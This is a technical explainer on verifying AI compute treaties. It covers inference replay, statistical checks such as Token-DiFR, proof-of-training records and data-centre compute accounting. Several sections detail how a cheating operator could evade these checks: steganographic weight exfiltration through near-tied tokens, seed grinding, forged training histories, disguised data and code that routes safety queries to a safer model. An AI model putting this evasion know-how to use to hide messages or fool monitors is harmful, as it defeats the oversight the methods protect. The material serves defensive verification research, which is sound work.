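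The alternative is to use batch-invariant kernels, which *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) defines as kernels that return exactly the same bits for a request whatever the size of the batch, the other requests in it and the request's position. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the main operations that add up many numbers, including matrix multiplication. Willison (2025) notes that the lab's code ran a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters deterministically on vLLM, a widely used serving program. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes applying the same approach to SGLang, another serving program.

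Serving programs normally choose the fastest kernel for each batch, so using a fixed method can slow them down. If it slowed the illustrative site by 10%, the Prover would lose the work of about 10,000 accelerators. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) suggests that the loss can be small. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference of a frontier model, and describes the overall overhead as minimal and the added overhead of generating tokens as negligible. These are the developer's own descriptions, and Cankaya and colleagues call the overhead "supposedly minimal".

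Other developers are trying to reduce the slowdown. According to *Detent* (2026), a system called CoRun fills each batch up to a fixed size so that ordinary kernels always receive inputs of the same shape. LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed, repeats the calculation in a fixed order and withdraws any token that differs. *Detent*'s own method chooses kernels independently of the batch and is designed to run at close to normal speed on servers with several GPUs.

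With exact replay, an honest Prover's outputs would fail to match only because of hardware faults or missing log entries. Exact replay would also remove the natural variation in which a cheating Prover might hide a message.

### Testing small differences statistically

Where exact replay is impractical, the Verifier can ask whether the differences are small enough for rounding to explain. Karvonen and colleagues developed a method called Token-DiFR for this. It works as follows:

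1. The cluster gives the model the prompt and the recorded answer together. The model calculates the scores at every position in one pass, with each position following the recorded text, so one mismatch does not derail the rest.
2. The cluster regenerates the random numbers from the seed and finds the token with the highest total at each position.
3. If the recorded token is the winner, its gap is zero. Otherwise, the gap is the winner's total minus the recorded token's total.
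4. The cluster caps extreme gaps, averages them over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

In the earlier example, the recorded token was "sunny", and the replay gave totals of 2.32 for "sunny" and 2.33 for "warm". Rounding can easily explain this gap of 0.01. If the replay had given "sunny" a total of −3, the gap would have been 5.33, and the Verifier would have had reason to suspect that a different model, seed or setting was used.

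A model typically processes three to five times as many tokens a second when it reads a complete answer in one pass as when it writes one. But reading the recorded answer would break Cankaya's rule that the untrusted executor never sees it, since an altered executor could return false scores to make the answer appear to match. The instructor could instead reveal each token only after receiving the scores for its position, but the check would then lose its speed advantage.

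Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. The honest runs used two types of NVIDIA GPU, the A100 and H200, with the model on either one chip or four. In the dishonest runs, the researchers changed one setting at a time:

- They used the wrong seed.
- They raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.
- They quantised the model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits, in this case 4 bits instead of 16.
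- They quantised the cache, which holds intermediate results from earlier tokens, to 8 bits.

Quantisation matters for compute accounting because a Prover could declare the full model, run a quantised version, and use the time saved for a secret job. More than 95% of the tokens may still match, so the Verifier needs to compare enough tokens to detect the small excess of mismatches.

The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model and the hardest of the three to check. A score of 1 means the test separated honest from dishonest batches perfectly, and 0.5 means it did no better than guessing. The scores cover only thresholds at which at most 1% of honest batches would raise an alarm.

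| Change | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit model | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The method missed the temperature change because the honest runs on different GPUs varied too much. When the Verifier used the same GPU type, layout and software as the Prover, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change.

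The researchers drew these tokens from many answers, so the test applies to the batch as a whole. This weakens the earlier sampling calculation, which assumed that a false record fails whenever the Verifier checks it. An answer of a few hundred tokens could expose a 4-bit model, but detecting an 8-bit cache takes thousands of tokens. If the Prover used the cheaper cache for only 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would include about three of them, too few to shift the average noticeably.

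A simpler test would measure how likely the model was to write the recorded words, without using the seed. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a Prover could defeat this test by quantising the model, then adjusting its temperature until the average likelihood matched that of honest runs. The simpler test then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the change. Token-DiFR uses the seed, which leaves few acceptable outputs and makes it much harder for the Prover to hide a change this way.

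They also checked five public services that offered the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, with random sampling switched off. Two services' results were consistent with the precision they advertised, and the other three differed more from the reference. At least two of those three used an older template for combining the customer's message with standard instructions, which probably explained much of the difference. A mismatch can therefore come from an incomplete declaration, so an agreement would have to specify templates and software as well as the model.

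Neither the 2025 tests nor the table covers speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. Karvonen and colleagues suggest logging whether the main model accepted, replaced or added each token. The cluster could then replay both models, but it would need a slightly different procedure for each variant of the technique.

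### Hiding a message in the variation

If the Verifier tolerates small differences, the Prover can choose among the tolerated tokens to send a message. For example, it might write "warm" for a 0 and "sunny" for a 1 whenever the two are almost equally likely. The answers would read normally, and an accomplice posing as a customer could decode them.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculated how much information could escape this way in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They counted the tokens that the Verifier would accept at each position. If it would accept only one, the Prover has no choice and can send no information. A choice among n acceptable tokens carries log₂ n bits, so two tokens allow one bit and eight allow three.

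Their detector first estimates how likely each token is, given the seed and some rounding noise, and accepts likely tokens as safe. It labels an unlikely token "suspicious" if it is among the model's eight highest-scoring tokens before the random numbers are added. A suspicious token can carry at most three bits. The detector labels any other unlikely token "dangerous" and raises an alarm.

They tested this on 500 prompts with answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the Prover could send less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum information without triggering the detector, while the detector wrongly flagged one honest token in 10,000. (The abstract gives the false-positive rate as 10^-2, but the list of contributions gives it as 10^-2 percent, the figure Cankaya and colleagues use.) The maximum is the information in a free choice among the model's 151,936 tokens, which is log₂ 151,936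 ≈ 17 bits per token, so 0.5% of it is about 0.09 bits.

Cankaya and colleagues rounded this up to 0.1 bits a token for their estimate of the covert channel in model outputs. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the Prover could send

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 4 × 10^7 bits a second,

or 40 megabits a second. Sending a one-terabyte model (8 × 10^12 bits) would take 2 × 10^5 seconds, or about 2.3 days. Without replay, a free choice of every token would let the same site send it in about 20 minutes.

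This is a worst-case estimate. It assumes that every GPU serves customers at full speed and that the Prover controls every answer and uses all the freedom the detector allows. It also applies a result from one fairly small model to the whole site. Rinberg and colleagues expect real leaks to be much slower than their bound. In their example, which uses a service that sends far less text, replay extends the time to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

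The 200-fold reduction probably overstates the benefit of replay, because the baseline is a Prover that can send random tokens. A Prover that wanted its answers to read normally would have fewer tokens to choose from even without replay.

The bound also describes how much the Prover can send in answers that would pass a check. The Prover might instead fill a few answers with data and hope that the Verifier does not check them. If one answer in 1,000 consisted entirely of freely chosen tokens, the large site could send the one-terabyte model in about 13 days. Exact replay would not help with unchecked answers, so the Verifier would need thousands of random checks in that time to be likely to catch one of the data-filled answers.

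A Prover that could choose the seeds could use them to hide a message in its answers. It might try about 1,000 seeds and use one whose answer happened to encode the next ten bits of the message. Re-running the model with that seed would produce the same answer, so the check would pass. Rinberg and colleagues therefore assume that the Prover cannot choose or influence the seeds. The parties could generate them with the same joint coin flip that the gateway uses for packet headers.

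### Deciding when honest mismatches become suspicious

At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, 300 answers of 500 tokens each would produce about 15 false alarms. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports that at least 98% of honest series of 250 answers triggered an alarm when one was raised at the first dangerous token, under one version of Rinberg and colleagues' rules. Across four models, 0.4% to 1.75% of honest tokens differed from the replay, but 41% to 87% of complete answers contained at least one difference.

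They propose adding up weak evidence across answers instead. Suppose that 10% of honest answers contain a mismatch where the winning token led by a wide margin. The Verifier starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 2.8 after each answer that contains such a mismatch and by 0.8 after each answer that does not. For honest answers, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1,

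so the expected score does not grow. If the Prover's messages raised the share to 30%, the score would typically reach 200 after about 35 answers. A theorem in probability guarantees that an honest Prover's score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The real method adjusts the multipliers as evidence accumulates and combines seven definitions of a wide margin. Including possible errors in measuring the honest rate, it keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 1%.

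In off-chip verification, the relevant attacker knows the seed, since the Prover has to use it to produce the answer. This attacker can change a token only when two candidates nearly tie, which is also when honest mismatches are most common. When a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model leaked 0.026 bits a token, the method raised an alarm in every test series, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never detected a leak of 0.030 bits a token within 250 answers, because honest mismatches at wide margins were more common on that model.

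At the site with 200,000 GPUs, a leak of 0.030 bits per token could still send out a one-terabyte model in about eight days. Checking more answers might expose the leak, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that replay cannot stop the theft of small secrets. Their guarantee also holds only if the monitored traffic resembles the honest traffic used for calibration. A change in customers' prompts or the serving software could invalidate the guarantee, so the Verifier would have to recalibrate, preferably with runs on hardware it trusts.

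Cankaya and colleagues suggest another way to limit the leak. The server would send its scores for about 50 leading tokens to a monitored device. The device would add enough noise to the scores to hide rounding differences, then choose the token and return it. They estimate that the exchange would take microseconds, compared with about 30 milliseconds to generate the token. Nobody has shown that the noise could remove the hidden message without making the answers worse.

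### Replay on different hardware

Exact replay is easiest on the same type of chip with the same software. Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee the same result on another type of chip, and may not guarantee it if the Prover spreads the AI model across a different number of chips. According to *Detent*, a method called TBIK deals with a change in the number of chips by fixing the order in which they combine their subtotals.

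The statistical method can compare outputs from different chips, but less precisely. Karvonen and colleagues also tested fingerprints of a model's activations, which the Prover would save while generating an answer. To detect an 8-bit cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B almost perfectly, they needed an average of 0.375 bytes of fingerprint per token when both sides used H200s. They needed 30 bytes, 80 times as much, when the Prover used A100s and the Verifier used H200s.

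Serving software can affect outputs as much as the chip does. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the unaltered Qwen3-30B-A3B on an H200 with HuggingFace's software instead of vLLM, the largest 1% of gaps began at 2.26, compared with 1.35 for the 4-bit version on vLLM. They excluded the HuggingFace runs from their main set of honest results because including such large gaps would have made cheating harder to detect. The parties to an agreement would likewise have to decide which software's results count as honest.

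The Verifier may be unable to buy the Prover's chips, particularly if the Prover designs its own. Cankaya and colleagues suggest reproducing the chips' rounding in software instead. They cite Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) on accurate models of NVIDIA's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. Researchers would have to extend these models from individual circuits to the whole process of generating an answer, including how the kernels divide the sums and how the chips exchange results.

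Such a simulation would probably run much more slowly than the original chip, but the cluster could handle this. At 300 checks a day, a single rack could spend over 20,000 times as much accelerator time on each check as an average request originally needed. Reproducing every rounding step correctly is harder, because a small error in the simulation could make honestly reported answers fail the check.

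### What a match proves

A successful replay shows that the declared model can produce the recorded answer from the recorded prompt. If the Prover could not choose the seed, the replay is also strong evidence that the answer came from the declared process, because it would be very hard to write a different message that passed the same test at every token.

Matching activations show that the text and activations belong together, but not that the declared model chose the words. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a Prover could write any text it liked, run the model over it and save genuine activation fingerprints. Combining the fingerprints with the seed test would check both the model's calculations and its choice of tokens.

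Even a perfect match does not show how much computing the Prover used. If random sampling is off and the same prompt comes in twice, the Prover could send a stored answer the second time and claim its chips had generated it again. A fresh random seed for each request would make this harder. Many honest services also reuse stored intermediate results to save work, and the declaration would have to include this reuse, or the Verifier would credit the Prover with more work than its chips did.

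A match also doesn't show what the other chips were doing. A secret training run wouldn't change customers' answers, so they would all still match when re-run. The Verifier has to find the run through compute accounting, sensors or internal taps.

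## Re-running parts of a training run and spotting fabricated records

Replayed answers would all match even if the Prover had lied about how it trained the model that produced them. Verifying a treaty that limits training therefore requires checking the training itself, including how much computing it took and which data it used. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, but training software already saves checkpoints, so the airgapped cluster can separately repeat the segment between any two neighbouring checkpoints.

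### Replaying one segment

A checkpoint has to contain everything that affects the next training step. Besides the weights, this usually includes the optimiser state, such as running averages of earlier gradients that help set the size of each update. An off-chip check could then work as follows:

1. Before training starts, the Prover sends the Verifier hashes of the data, code and settings. During training, taps on the storage network hash each checkpoint as the machines save it.
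2. After the run, the Verifier picks a segment at random.
3. The Prover loads the segment's first and last checkpoints, its training data and the code into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes.
4. The cluster trains from the first checkpoint and compares its result with the last one.

The two results may differ slightly because of rounding, as they do for replayed answers. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) measures the error by dividing the distance between the two sets of final weights by the average distance the weights moved in the original segment and the repeat. If the weights moved 10 units both times and finished 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. The parties would set the tolerance from honest runs.

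Replaying training takes far more computing than replaying customer requests. Suppose the Prover declares a run of 2 × 10^25 operations, the estimate for GPT-4, and divides it into 1,000 segments. A rack of 72 accelerators, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about eight days to repeat one segment and over a year to repeat 50. With 10,000 segments, the same rack could repeat 50 in about 40 days. Shavit notes that a checkpoint may take up terabytes. At 5 terabytes each, 10,000 checkpoints would fill about 1,800 disks of 28 terabytes, which would cost €0.9 million at the earlier price of €500 per disk. It makes sense to save checkpoints often because the disks are much cheaper than a larger cluster.

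Choi and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the computation. The Prover would retrain the chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often, and the Verifier would choose a smaller piece to repeat. A cheating Prover could put the whole discrepancy into one piece, so a purely random choice would probably miss it.

### From stolen models to treaty violations

The method began as a way to settle disputes over stolen models. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) wanted to let developers prove that they had done the work of training a model. They assumed that a thief had the finished weights and the dataset but did not know the random choices made during training. They counted a forged record as a success only if making it took less computing than honest training. They argued, but did not prove, that working backwards from the finished weights would take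 at least as much computing as training.

One test of replay used two small image classifiers, each trained for 200 passes through 50,000 images, with 390 steps per pass. On a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models, repeating a single step of the smaller network gave an error of 0.001. Repeating the whole run gave an error of 0.955, even with the same starting weights and data order, because small differences accumulated. Software settings meant to remove randomness reduced this to 0.569, but they slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and did not help the larger network. Saving one checkpoint per pass was enough to keep the error well below 1.

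Batch-invariant kernels such as DeepSeek's should now make the replay of an honest run match the original more closely, but a Prover could still present a false record that replays perfectly.

Later researchers found several ways to forge records. Choi and colleagues describe attacks in which the forger picks starting weights that look random but are close to the target model. In other attacks, the forger constructs or reorders training data so that each update moves the weights towards the target. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists resistance to such attacks as an unsolved problem, along with making the checks practical for very large training runs.

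A Prover trying to cheat on a treaty would be better equipped to forge records than the thief Jia and colleagues considered. Shavit pointed out that the Prover carried out the original training, so it has the true record and can alter it. It might also be willing to use twice the original computing to hide a violation. Shavit called the required check "proof-of-training-transcript" and left it as an open problem.

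Shavit's later work with Choi and Duvenaud focused on proving which data produced a model, which they called "proof-of-training-data". They required a training record to be faithful and unique. A record is faithful if the training it describes really leads from each checkpoint to the next. It is unique if the Prover could not, in practice, find different data that would honestly produce the same final weights. Re-running parts of the training tests faithfulness, but uniqueness depends on restricting how the Prover may train and keep records.

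### One false join among 1,000 segments

Suppose the Prover trains one model on permitted data and another on forbidden data, then continues training the second model on permitted data. Its record combines the early checkpoints of the first model with the late checkpoints of the second. If the record has 1,000 segments, 999 replay correctly and only the segment linking the two models is false.

If the Verifier replays 50 different segments at random, it has a 5% chance (50/1,000) of including the join. To raise the chance to 95%, it would have to replay 950 segments. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend checking every segment with a test that takes little compute, so that the Verifier can save replay for the suspicious ones.

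The simplest such test measures how far the weights move between checkpoints. When Jia and colleagues joined two runs, the weights jumped much further at the join than in any honest update. Replaying the largest update in each pass through the data would have found the jump, while replaying the same number of random steps would have had only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. But a forger who knew the rule could raise the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, to create several large, genuine updates in each pass. The Verifier would then replay those instead of the join. Jia and colleagues suggested checking more updates, including some random ones, and watching for the loss of performance that such large steps would probably cause.

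A forger could also invent intermediate checkpoints that spread the jump over many small moves. Choi and colleagues found that memorisation exposes these inventions. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, then gradually loses some of this advantage. They measure memorisation as

average loss on held-out texts − loss on the training text,

where loss is the model's prediction error and held-out texts are ones that the Prover kept out of training. Suppose the average held-out loss is 3.20 at two successive checkpoints. If the loss on a particular text falls from 3.18 to 3.00, its memorisation score rises from 0.02 to 0.20, which suggests that the model trained on it between those checkpoints. Invented checkpoints do not show this pattern. At a join between two real runs, the model also lacks the fading memory of the earlier data in the record.

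The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Testing only 1% of the data in each segment was enough to expose invented checkpoints. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, where the effect was clearer in larger models. But it seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate falls. The experiments covered only language models.

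These tests take an estimated 1.3% of the computing used for training. For a run the size of GPT-4's, that would still occupy the 72-accelerator rack for about 100 days. But the number of texts the Verifier needs from each segment might not grow with the segment's length. In the GPT-2 experiment, 1% of a segment was about 5 million tokens. If the larger run used 10 trillion tokens in 1,000 segments, 5 million tokens would be 0.05% of each segment, and the tests would take about five days. Someone would have to confirm that such a small share is enough for a frontier model.

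### Data missing from the record

Memorisation tests cannot find texts that the Prover leaves out of its record, because the Verifier does not know which texts to try. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one segment of the GPT-2 run, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% more as computer code. The memorisation test showed nothing unusual, but the weights moved further than expected, and replaying the segment confirmed the change.

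The Prover could hide the extra movement by skipping some declared data and training on the same amount of secret data instead. Choi and colleagues therefore look for texts whose memorisation rose unusually little. Suppose the rise is below a chosen cut-off for 10% of held-out texts and 1% of texts the model trained on. If the Prover skipped half of a segment, about 5.5% of the segment's declared texts would fall below the cut-off (half of 10% plus half of 1%). Dividing 5.5% by the 10% for held-out texts gives 55%, an upper estimate of the share skipped. In the experiments, this estimate distinguished honest segments from ones in which the Prover had skipped as little as 5% of the data.

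The tests can miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments. This matters little for a limit on total computing, because 5% more data in one segment out of 1,000 adds only 0.005% to the run, and a Prover that added 5% to every segment would risk failing at the first replay. It is a serious problem for a ban on particular data, since a few texts can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. Choi and colleagues also warn that a Prover might mask large changes by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while.

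### Making a false history hard to construct

A training record can give a false history even if every segment replays correctly. In the crudest case, the Prover presents a finished forbidden model as the random starting point of a new run and then adds a few honest training steps. Jia and colleagues used a statistical test to check whether starting weights are random, which would catch this forgery but can miss more careful ones.

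Choi and colleagues instead have the software calculate the starting weights and the data order from a seed that depends on the whole dataset:

seed = H(H(text 1), H(text 2), …, H(last text), r).

H is a hash function, and r is a 32-bit number that lets the Prover run several experiments on the same data. Changing one comma in the data changes the seed, which changes all the starting weights and the order of the texts. A forger who wants to write data that push the weights in a chosen direction needs to know what the weights will be when the model sees those data, but the order is not known until all the data are fixed. The memorisation tests then check that training followed this order, if the Prover saves at least two checkpoints per pass.

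They give reasons to think that finding a second suitable dataset would be extremely hard, but they do not prove it. Baker and colleagues add other constraints that a forged record would have to satisfy:

- The replay must reproduce values that the Prover did not choose to record, such as gradients that taps sampled at random moments. A forger would have to match these as well as the checkpoints.
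- Checkpoints must exist by the time their hashes reach the Verifier. The Verifier could also send a fresh random number during the run and require the software to use it, which would show that later results came after that moment.
- Most gradients should not closely resemble one another, as they might if the data had been designed to pull the weights towards a target.
- Performance should improve roughly as it does in similar training runs, although these trends are too imprecise to settle a dispute alone.

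Baker and colleagues also point out that compute accounting can limit how much compute the Prover has for forgery. If the site has no unexplained capacity, the Prover can use no more than the declared run was supposed to use. This makes the problem more like the one Jia and colleagues studied. However, the accounting itself depends on replay to show that the declared work is genuine, and a hidden site could supply the missing compute. The limit on spare capacity should therefore only supplement the other constraints.

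It is unclear which combination of constraints would be enough. The Verifier has one advantage in that the Prover must commit to a record before it knows every test. Shavit suggests keeping some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. In Cankaya's cluster, the Prover must approve every program, so it would see a new test before the test ran, but it could no longer change the hashed record. Tests invented after a forgery was made could also expose it.

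### Code that hides what it does

Replay can repeat a deception if the Prover wrote it into the training code. Baker and colleagues imagine a file of "training data" that contains the finished weights in encoded form. The code copies these weights into the model while appearing to perform normal updates. The cluster gets the declared result every time, although no training has taken place.

They would require the code to follow the structure of gradient descent, the usual method of training:

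new weights = old weights + u(gradients so far).

One function calculates the loss from the weights and data, another derives the gradient, and a short update rule, u, turns current and earlier gradients into a change in the weights. The code for u might be under 10,000 characters of Python. The cluster would connect the functions itself and isolate them from one another, so the update rule could not read weights hidden in the data. The cluster could also replace the Prover's gradient function with one that both sides trust.

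The Verifier could then focus on the code that runs the model and calculates the loss. It might use a language model to look for suspicious features, or a mathematical proof that the code behaves correctly, although such proofs could severely restrict programmers. An honest Prover might have to supply a simple version of the code for inspection as well as the fast version it used, and the cluster would check that their results agree.

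Code can also mislead when the model is in use, for example by sending safety questions to a safer model. Detecting this is easier than finding hidden behaviour in software in general, because the Verifier has the recorded inputs and only has to check whether the code often behaved deceptively on those, not on every possible input.

The training data need a separate inspection, because accurate records can contain disguised material. A Prover might replace the four letters of a DNA sequence with four ordinary English words. Checking word frequencies would expose this, but a better disguise might imitate normal text. Baker and colleagues also suggest measuring how well an existing model predicts the data, having a language model inspect them, and tracing random samples to their origin. Even a public source could contain a planted message, so they consider requiring public datasets to be old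 enough that planting one would be impractically slow, although this would keep honest developers from using recent data.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The attempts do not exist when training begins, so the Prover cannot commit to them in advance. Shavit raised this problem in 2023, and Choi and colleagues say their method does not cover it.

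A partial answer for data that arrive in large batches is to have the Prover hash each batch before training on it and use the hash to set a new order for that batch. But in reinforcement learning, the Prover already knows the current weights when it produces the next batch, so it could still write attempts that push the model in a chosen direction.

Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the Prover did not generate the data in a way that would help an attack. The cluster could replay a sample of the attempts with the methods used for customer requests. The record would have to identify the checkpoint and seed behind each attempt, and the parties would generate the seeds jointly. The cluster would then re-run the scoring program and the training step. LMSYS presents deterministic inference as a step towards reproducible reinforcement learning, and reproducibility would make these comparisons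 easier.

Attempts that use outside tools are harder to replay. If a model searches the web during training, the same search may give different results months later. Taps at the edge can show that the recorded results entered the building, but they cannot rule out that an accomplice's website invented them. A Verifier might therefore accept only simulated tasks that it can rerun, or limit how much training may depend on outside responses.

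### Training across several sites

Jia and colleagues also designed their method for a model owner who divides training among workers that may not be trustworthy. Each worker proves its updates to the owner. A Verifier could apply this to a run at three sites that exchange gradients. It would recompute a sample of each site's contributions from the declared weights and data. Without this check, the Prover could pass off gradients from a secret fourth site as the work of a declared one. The edge taps help, because data leaving one site should match data entering another.

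To repeat a complete step, the cluster needs the contributions from all three sites and a record of how the software combined them. If one site is outside the agreement, the cluster can confirm that adding that site's gradients gives the next checkpoint, but not what data they came from or how much computing they took.

A Prover could also split a long run into several short ones, each starting where the previous one stopped. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from verifiably random weights. That rule would be too strict for developers who adapt existing models, so Jia and colleagues would instead accept trained starting weights that come with their own proof. A longer chain of proofs is more likely to include a false failure. If each honest record has a 99% chance of passing, a chain of ten has only about a 90% chance, so the parties would need a way to recheck failures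 before treating them as violations.

### Work that is not AI

AI accelerators can also run climate models, physics simulations and searches for new drugs. Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish such work from training using a chip's logs, and proposed exempting some chips until better methods existed. Exempting 10% of the chips at the illustrative site would leave enough computing power for more than one secret GPT-4-sized training run every 90 days.

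Baker and colleagues would use replay for many of these jobs too. A simulation can save its state at regular intervals, and the cluster can repeat the work between a randomly chosen saved state and the next one. In a drug search that scores a million molecules, the cluster can recalculate the scores of a random sample. For weather and climate simulations, the repeated segments must be short or the arithmetic exact, because tiny rounding differences grow quickly.

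Some of the defences against forged training records do not work for simulations. A simulation does not memorise training data, and its starting conditions may have to describe the real atmosphere instead of coming from a random seed. The Verifier can still require the replay to reproduce values that the taps recorded, check when the results appeared, and change an input to see whether the output responds as expected. It also has to look for repeated jobs, because a Prover could run a simulation once and submit it several times under different names. Checking the code is harder than for AI training because simulations do not share a structure like gradient descent. The Verifier might need specialists in each field to recognise calculations that serve no purpose.

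## Checking that declared work accounts for the whole data centre

Even if every declared job is genuine, the Verifier still has to check whether the site could have run other jobs as well. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* divides the argument for compliance into two claims, that none of the verified jobs contributed to a forbidden training run and that together they account for all the computation the site could have done.

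Suppose the Prover reports on a 30-day month at the illustrative site of 100,000 accelerators, a total of 72 million chip-hours. It declares 60% as training, 30% as inference, 5% as idle or failed and 3% as maintenance. The 2% left unaccounted for is 1.44 million chip-hours, equivalent to 2,000 accelerators for the whole month. They could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of the estimated total used to train GPT-4. This gap exceeds the 1.6% that the parties allowed for missing work in the earlier example, even before counting any errors in the other entries.

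### Joining the records

The Prover's registry lists which job each accelerator ran and when. For each entry, the airgapped cluster looks up the traffic that the taps hashed at that time, the power readings for the same rack and any replay results.

Suppose the Prover declares that a rack of 72 accelerators spent an hour on inference, and the meter shows that the rack was busy throughout. At 2,000 tokens a second each, the accelerators should have produced about 518 million tokens. If the hashed traffic contains only 389 million, and a sample of the answers passes replay, the records account for 54 of the 72 accelerator-hours. The other 18 might have gone to secret work, or to processing unusually long prompts from customers. A shortfall in one hour proves little, but the Prover would need to explain one that recurred every night on the same racks.

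| Evidence | False claim it exposes | Why the other two miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Tap records | "We answered these requests last Tuesday" (the Prover invented them later) | The declared model really gives those answers, and the chips really were busy |
| Power readings | "These accelerators were idle" | A secret job that stays inside its racks leaves no tapped traffic and no record to replay |
| Replay | "The large model wrote these answers" (a cheaper version did) | The answers match their hashes, and the chips draw power whichever model they run |

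Bills provide another check on declared work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's computing as peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators, then check the sum of the jobs against the accelerator-hours they billed. A dishonest Prover could falsify its own bills, but the copies its customers keep could expose it.

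### Testing the entries

To check the training entry, the cluster needs a count of the operations the declared jobs required. Baker and colleagues suggest calculating this from the model, data and code, or re-running parts of the job while software or the chip's own counters record the operations. At 40% of peak speed, 43.2 million chip-hours correspond to 6.2 × 10^25 operations. If the Prover reached 42%, it needed only 41.1 million chip-hours and had 2.1 million left over, which is more than the unexplained remainder.

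The cluster can time the segments it replays, but the original run probably used more chip-hours on them. Its accelerators had to wait for gradients from tens of thousands of others, which a single rack never does. The Verifier has to estimate this extra time from the site's network design or from similar runs elsewhere.

Sensors are the main test of the idle entry, but even an idle chip's power varies. Kimpson and colleagues found that an A100 drew 62.9 watts before any program had used it. Immediately after heavy work it drew 96.2 watts, then fell to 76.5 watts over five readings. Allowing for meter error, the range is 41 watts. In the worst case, that could power hidden 8-bit arithmetic equal to 26% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. Across 5,000 supposedly idle A100s, the hidden work would equal the full 16-bit capacity of about 1,300.

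The worst case assumes arithmetic on zeros, so useful work could not reach it. The highest readings also lasted only briefly, and the Verifier could expect a chip that has been idle for hours to draw less. It is easier to switch idle chips off. The only drawback is the delay in restarting them, although Scher and Thiergart consider shutdowns in general too costly except in emergencies or for short periods. Machines under maintenance can be switched off too, except when technicians need them running for tests.

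The next table assumes an error for each entry. These are illustrative figures, since nobody has measured such errors for a whole site.

| Entry | Chip-hours | Assumed error | Hours it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 43.2 million | 3% | 1.30 million |
| Inference | 21.6 million | 5% | 1.08 million |
| Idle or failed | 3.6 million | 10% | 0.36 million |
| Maintenance | 2.16 million | 10% | 0.22 million |
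| Unexplained | 1.44 million | – | 1.44 million |

In the worst case, the Prover could hide 4.4 million chip-hours over 90 days, or 6.1% of the site's total. That is enough for about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, almost as many as it took to train GPT-4. The four errors are added together, giving 3.0 million chip-hours, because a cheating Prover can push them all in the same direction. If they were random and independent, they would typically combine to 1.7 million.

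Besides better measurement, Scher and Thiergart suggest narrowing the gap by restricting what some chips can do, so that the Verifier needs to know less about them. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other and very slow ones to the rest of the site. The group could send out text but could not exchange gradients fast enough to join a large training run, however efficiently it worked. If all the inference ran in such groups and the treaty limited only large training runs, the inference error would no longer matter and the worst case would fall to 4.6%. Scher and Thiergart warn that new training methods might get around the restriction, and that it could rule out services that send images or video.

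### Claims that inflate the account

A Prover can also overstate how much computing a genuine job needed. The traffic matches its hashes, the replay gives the right result and the chips were busy, but they spent part of the time on undeclared work.

The simplest way to hide computation is to run a job once and declare it several times. If the Prover passed off stored answers as newly generated for a tenth of the declared inference, it would gain about 2.2 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues propose that the Verifier look for exact and approximate duplicates and require them to be rare, so the Prover would have to make reasonable use of stored results. Random sampling would hardly help, because 300 records drawn from a billion would almost never include both copies. The cluster would need a separate fingerprint of every request. Even then, changing one word would defeat an exact comparison,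 and a looser one would flag honest work, such as training twenty similar models to compare their settings.

The Prover could instead submit code with needless calculations that it never actually ran. The code might include an extra layer and later multiply that layer's output by zero. The cluster performs the extra work during replay, gets the declared result and credits the Prover with the time. If 5% of the declared training operations were of this kind, the Prover would again gain about 2.2 million chip-hours. (If it really had run them, it would have wasted electricity but hidden nothing.)

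Baker and colleagues propose using a compiler and a language model to find unused calculations in the declared work, and checking whether the trained model performs as well as its declared computing would suggest. They consider this kind of padding the hardest form of inflation to counter. A compiler may detect a multiplication by zero, but it can't determine whether a layer that slightly changes the answer was worth including. Performance trends are also too imprecise to reveal 5% padding.

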